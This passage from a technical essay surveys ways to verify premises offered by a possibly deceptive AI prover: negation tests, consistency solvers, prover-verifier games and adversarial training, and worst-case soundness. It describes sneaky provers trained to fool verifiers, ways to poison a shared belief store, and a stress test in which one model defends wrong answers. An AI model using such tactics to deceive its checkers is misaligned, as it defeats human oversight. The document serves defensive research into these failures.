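A premise check could use the same guarantee by accepting a premise only if the set contains "true" and not "false". With 95% coverage, at most 5% of all premises would then be both false and accepted. However, the guarantee assumes that new premises resemble the labelled examples. A prover that searches for premises the verifier gets wrong breaks this assumption, even if the paraphraser is perfectly closed.

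### Asking about the negation

The operator can also ask the verifier about the premise and its negation, and reject the premise if the verifier accepts both. If the acceptance rates are the same as before and the verdicts are independent, a false premise passes 0.5% of the time, because the verifier must accept it (10%) and reject its true negation (5%). A true premise passes 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90). This check lets through fewer false premises than a majority vote over five wordings, but it rejects more true ones.

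The test also catches some errors that paraphrasing would miss. A verifier that overlooks the "not" in a false premise could accept most paraphrases that also contain "not", but it would also accept the premise's negation, so the test would reject the premise. The test can also reject a vague sentence, because the verifier may accept both the sentence and its negation. For example, "copper reacts to magnets" and "copper does not react to magnets" are each true on some reading.

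A false premise passes this test if the verifier is consistently wrong about it, affirming the premise and denying its negation. The test can also reject well-known truths. In their survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) mention that Llama 2 70B affirmed both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not. Newer models still often ignored negation in the tests by Yoon and colleagues, so the loss of completeness could be considerable.

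The check also requires a correct negation. The negation of "some metals are magnetic" is "no metals are magnetic". If the system writes "some metals are not magnetic" instead, both sentences are true, so the verifier will affirm both, treat that as a contradiction, and reject a true premise. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using problems that come with statements in formal logic, which a program can negate mechanically, and acknowledges that negation in ordinary language is harder. When the verdicts on a hypothesis and its negation contradict each other, that system uses another prompt to choose between them. Against a prover, rejecting the premise is safer, because the extra prompt gives a false premise another chance to be accepted.

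The operator could leave the premise unchanged and negate the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that questions of the form "Is it not…?" can sound as if they expect a "yes", and uses "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?" instead. Keeping the premise unchanged avoids errors in rewriting it, but the verifier then judges only the prover's wording.

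### Consistency across many statements

The negation test compares two statements, but a false premise may also conflict with many other statements the verifier accepts. *BeliefBank* used such conflicts to correct a model's answers about 85 animals and plants. It combined the stored answers with hand-checked rules such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". A constraint solver, like the one in the later system by Kassner and colleagues, then relabelled answers to reduce the conflicts. For example, the model had said that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

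Most of the model's original errors were false acceptances. It affirmed about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it affirmed were true. Adding the solver raised the F1 score, which combines these two measures, from 69.3 to 85.8, and raised consistency with the rules from 72.5% to 96.0%. This is a large gain against false acceptances, the errors that help a prover, but the model was small, dated from 2021, and had accepted statements such as "a poodle is a bathroom".

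Writing rules by hand isn't practical for arbitrary premises. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) replaced them with an entailment model that estimates which answers support or contradict each other. Their system, ConCoRD, raised F1 on the BeliefBank data from 0.831 to 0.914 for the smaller of two models and from 0.855 to 0.931 for the larger. With hand-checked rules in place of the entailment model, the smaller model was more consistent (0.934 against 0.920) but had a lower F1 (0.862 against 0.914).

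In the system by Kassner and colleagues, the links between each statement and its negation contributed most to consistency. Removing these links lowered consistency from 96.1% to 90.4% on a development set, while removing the rules that connect premises to conclusions lowered it only to 93.8%.

Cheng and colleagues describe several other approaches. Maieutic Prompting generates explanations for both the truth and the falsity of a statement and uses a solver to find the most consistent set. LoCo-LMs fine-tunes a model on facts and logical rules to make its answers more consistent. Another method fine-tunes models for fact-checking with context from a knowledge graph, a structured collection of facts. Cheng and colleagues warn that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve others, and that exhaustive checks come to require a lot of computation. Checking every chain of three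 among n statements takes time proportional to n³, so ten times as many statements take about a thousand times as long.

A prover can also exploit a shared store of beliefs. In BeliefBank, the model correctly labeled "a rat is a cat" false, but the solver changed the label to true because several weak rules, triggered by beliefs such as "rats catch mice" and "rats have tails", together outweighed the model's answer. If accepted premises entered the store, a prover could submit many true but suggestive statements until the solver accepted a false one. Checking several wordings of each submitted statement would not prevent this, because the statements are true and would pass.

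## Training the verifier against deceptive provers

Asking about more wordings doesn't change the verifier, so it keeps making the same mistakes. An operator can instead train the verifier on false premises that fool it. Finding these premises by hand is slow, so the operator trains another model to write them. The operator then retrains the verifier on these premises and repeats the process against the new verifier.

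*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formulated this idea as a game between two neural networks. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it a message and earns a reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if the correct answer is "no". Later experiments usually split the prover's job into two roles. A helpful prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct answers, and a deceptive or "sneaky" prover is rewarded for convincing it of wrong ones. The verifier learns to tell correct arguments from wrong ones.

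Let p be the probability the verifier assigns to "yes". The prover is trained to minimise its loss, which is −log p on every question. The verifier's loss is −log p when the right answer is "yes" and −log(1 − p) when it is "no".

### Why the verifier should move first

In this game, each player moves by choosing a whole strategy, meaning its network's weights, and the player that moves second can adapt to the first. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play, which differ in who moves first and in when the players see the particular question. For each order, they asked whether every equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy, gives a sound and complete check.

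| Order of play | Does every equilibrium give a sound and complete check? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier before prover, with the question after the verifier's move | Yes | – |
| Both at once, then the question | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, then the question | No | The prover reveals nothing |
| Any order in which the verifier sees the question before it moves | No | The verifier just outputs the answer to that question |

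The prover-first failure follows from the shape of the prover's loss. Suppose the right answer is yes half the time. If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier can do no better than assign yes a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the messages reveal enough for the verifier to assign 0.9 to true cases and 0.1 to false ones, the prover's average loss rises to 1.20, because its loss increases more on the false cases than it decreases on the true ones. A prover that moves first therefore does best by hiding the truth, and the verifier learns nothing from it. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic.

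When the verifier moves first, it has to account for the prover's response. If its strategy is not sound and complete, it can do better by switching to one that is, since the prover will then give correct proofs. This argument assumes that the verifier has such a strategy available.

### What the order means for premises

A working premise check follows one of the good orders. The operator fixes the verifier, a premise comes up, and the prover chooses the wording. For the check to be sound, every false premise x must satisfy

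max over wordings w of x: P(verifier accepts w) ≤ ε

for some small ε. Training the verifier once on a fixed collection of deceptive wordings reverses the order, because those wordings can't respond to what the verifier learns. It may simply learn to recognise their style, and the prover can then switch to another.

Completeness requires less, because each true premise needs only one accepted wording that an honest prover can find. A strict verifier might reject every flowery sentence, true or false, and still be complete for provers that write plainly.

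Anil and colleagues tested whether a trained verifier would stay accurate against a prover that adapts after the verifier's training ends. In one task, the verifier had to determine the colour of a plus sign in a small image but could see only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or directly searched for the most convincing messages. The verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are right, was 1.0 against the first attack and 0.99 against the second. A verifier trained with a prover that only cooperated had a precision of 0 against both. Anil and colleagues note that wrong proofs the verifier would accept might still exist but be hard to find.

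In the image task, the prover's message directs the verifier to evidence it can look at. A claim-only premise check gives the verifier only a statement, such as "Copper is magnetic", with no evidence to examine. If the verifier has wrongly learned that copper is magnetic, it has no sound strategy for that premise, and the theorem doesn't apply. A check with documents is closer to the image task because the prover can point to a passage, much as every leaf in NELLIE must match a stored fact.

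### The first test with large language models

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ran the game with models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. One model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. The verifier was usually much smaller than the prover.

In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training data mixed solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, and half of them were correct. The provers then trained against this verifier by reinforcement learning. In the next round, the verifier and the provers restarted from their original weights, so only the collection of solutions carried over. The verifier and the provers trained on sets of problems that did not overlap.

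The sneaky prover needed more training steps in later rounds to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The two provers shared weights, so training for the helpful role might have slowed the sneaky one down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate sneaky provers from scratch with three different rewards, and these too generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier's pretraining used about a hundredth as much compute as the prover's, none of the attacks after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it used about a thousandth, two of the three attacks still found exploits until the last of the five rounds.

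A larger verifier wasn't always better, as one the same size as the prover did not become more robust over the training rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover so similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. Designs like Entailer, where a single network plays both roles, may have the same problem.

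The solutions that fooled the verifier became subtler, but not always by much. One from late in the fourth round contained the false premise that November has 11 days, and the verifier still gave it a high score. The verifier's training labels depended only on the final answer, so it was never directly trained to identify false premises.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people found the solutions easier to check by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. A model trained only for correct answers scored higher still, but people found its solutions much harder to judge. The team calls this loss of accuracy for the sake of clarity a "legibility tax".

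Contractors became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that tricks learned against a small model can also mislead people. This result comes from a ten-contractor pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

### Keeping the answer fixed

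A prover in this game chooses both the answer and its presentation. Kim and Lee (2026) separate the two in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver only to get answers right, then freeze its weights. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator receives the right answer so that it can avoid it, and argues for a wrong one.

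Their theorem again assumes that the verifier moves first. It shows that the players are at an equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the check is sound and complete. Soundness here means that the verifier rejects every possible text with a wrong answer, so when the solver is wrong, the translator can't keep its answer and still pass the check.

The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters as solver and translators, and a model with 1.5 billion as verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. The first two figures are almost certain to be close because the translator kept nearly every answer. The ordinary game's prover may have scored much lower for another reason, since it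 couldn't reason before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge.

There is less evidence on robustness. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, but the experiment had only two rounds. Kim and Lee did not run a human study and judged the translations' clarity from samples.

The design suits premises well because a prover that rewords "copper is magnetic" also keeps the content and changes the presentation. But Kim and Lee can check faithfulness by comparing two final answers, which is much easier than checking that two sentences make the same claim.

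### Labels that survive rewording

All these games require labels that show which texts are wrong. For mathematics problems, the team can compare the final answer with a known one. For premises, the operator could start from statements with known labels and have the sneaky prover reword them, but rewording may make a label incorrect.

Training makes this worse, because it rewards the sneaky prover for any accepted rewording still labeled false, even if the rewording has become true. Suppose 2% of its rewordings have become true, close to the 1.6% that Leite and colleagues found by hand. If the verifier accepts 90% of those and 5% of the rewordings that are still false, then 27% of the rewordings it accepts are true. If training then lowers the acceptance rate for false rewordings to 0.5%, that share rises to 79%. As the verifier improves, more of its apparent mistakes are errors in the labels,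 and further training on them teaches it to reject true statements such as "copper responds to magnetic fields".

The sneaky prover would also learn to produce more of these, since they are the easiest way to get a reward. An automatic test for preserved meaning would catch only some of them, as the errors of AtomEval's gate showed, so people would have to check at least a sample of the rewordings the verifier accepts.

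Labelling a reasoning step as right or wrong can take many model runs, even in mathematics. In *SPC* (2025), a sneaky generator alters one step of a correct solution, and another model then completes the solution many times from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. This method doesn't rely on a language model's opinion of the step, but it needs a known final answer to compare with, which a factual claim such as "Copper is magnetic" doesn't have by itself.

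*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a method that needs fewer resources. The generator also corrupts correct steps, and a program determines whether the result is wrong by comparing its overall text, its names and numbers, and its order of operations with a reference solution. The generator gets +1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for one that it catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. However, a correct step in unusual wording could differ enough from the reference to count as wrong, and the verifier would then learn to reject it.

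### How widely the deceptive prover searches

A verifier learns only from the deceptions that its opponent finds. Juneja and colleagues used their trained verifier to guide other models through mathematics problems, and reported accuracy 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest comparable verifier. The true gain is probably smaller, because one of the averages given for that rival is several points lower than its individual scores imply. Their verifier still missed some errors in which a solution applies a theorem without meeting its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced such errors.

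A premise check could have the same kind of gap. If the sneaky prover finds that exaggeration works, it may never try negation, and the verifier may remain weak against it. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments on exploited judges, much depended on the wordings a model already tended to produce.

To broaden the search, Juneja and colleagues reward both the generator and the verifier for varied output. Removing this reward lowered the guided model's accuracy by about four points in one test. Using a larger generator also improved results more than using a larger verifier. Like Kirchner and colleagues, they train the verifier on errors from both earlier generators and the current one, so that it keeps catching old errors as it learns to catch new ones. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) found that when a generator was trained against an opponent that also learns, its errors were harder for other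 models to correct than those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

None of these measures shows that the search was wide enough. If an attack takes more steps to succeed, that shows only that the verifier is harder for one kind of prover to fool. Another prover might find an exploit on its first try, perhaps by starting from wordings the first would almost never write.

### Verifiers that learn to reject too much

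A verifier can avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything, and some training methods push it towards doing so. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) had GPT-4o-mini judge short programs, half of them with a subtle bug, while GPT-4o models acted as provers. They repeatedly retrained the models on attempts where the verifier's verdict was right. In two of the set-ups, the verifier rejected most programs at the start, so most of its correct verdicts were rejections, and training on them made it reject even more.

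To remedy this, they replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in some of the training examples. This greatly reduced the drift and also reduced the number of programs the verifier got wrong every time. A premise check could use the same remedy, which again depends on correct labels.

Balanced training data isn't enough if true and false solutions differ in style. Kirchner and colleagues found that by the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly. A verifier can then reach high accuracy by recognising which prover wrote a solution instead of checking it. The two kinds of solution became hard to tell apart in later rounds with the reward that worked best, but they remained easy to separate with another reward, which prioritised whether a solution was right or wrong over how convincing it was. With that second reward,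 the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool.

The verifier could learn a shortcut and reject any true premise that sounds like the sneaky prover. If that prover favours confident, scientific phrasing, the verifier may learn to reject premises phrased that way. An operator can counter this by having a model reword true premises in the same styles and adding them to the training data. The data should also include true premises written by people and by models outside the game, because the helpful prover quickly learns which wordings the verifier accepts and stops producing the ones it wrongly rejects.

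### A low error rate is not soundness

Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish two training goals. The usual one is to minimise the average error, and the other is to minimise the error on the worst case. Suppose one verifier accepts each of 100 false premises 4% of the time, and another always accepts two of them and never accepts the other 98. The second has the lower average error, 2% against 4%, so ordinary training would select it. It is also easier for a prover to exploit, because either of the two premises works every time.

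The equivalence that Anil and colleagues proved depends on restricting the players' strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day show that it can fail without those restrictions, even when a sound and complete protocol exists. They restore it for their own version of the game by replacing average losses with worst-case losses. In their experiments, however, they trained on ordinary examples. To estimate the worst case, they ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time.

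In a stress test reported in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend a wrong option on each of the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it for up to 12 rounds. Neither model had been trained for this game. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.307).

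These rates are encouraging for an untrained verifier, but Zhang and colleagues warn that two fixed strategies don't cover what an adaptive prover could do. Sonnet never learned from its failures, and it had to defend a wrong answer on every question, including those Haiku could probably have answered correctly on its own.

Other runs with the same two models show how much the choice of question matters. When Sonnet tried to answer the GPQA questions honestly, its initial answer was wrong on 47, and Haiku accepted seven of those (14.9%) without any change. This rate is higher than in either deceptive test, probably because questions that Sonnet gets wrong are also hard for Haiku. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers but only 25.0% of its right ones. A prover free to choose its false premises would look for similarly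 hard questions.

More testing can lower the estimated average error without establishing soundness. If a verifier rejects all of 3,000 randomly chosen wordings of false premises, it could still accept up to about 0.1% of such wordings, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a prover with hundreds of tries has a fair chance of success. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same sentence, a single accepted wording of a false premise makes its worst-case error for that premise 100%.

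Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee of the stronger kind for checks whose chance of missing an error is known in advance. Their example is a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. If a person checks one of ten requirements at random against fixed records, a schedule that violates at least one of them has at least a 10% chance of failing, whatever the AI system argues. A bad schedule has less than a 10% chance of passing 22 such checks if they are carried out correctly. The guarantee holds for each false claim separately and doesn't depend on which deceptions anyone tested.

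For a premise such as "Copper is magnetic", which has no list of requirements to sample from, the nearest equivalent is checking random paraphrases. This would give a similar guarantee only if the verifier rejected at least a known share of the paraphrases of every false premise, and a verifier with a firm misconception can't meet that condition.
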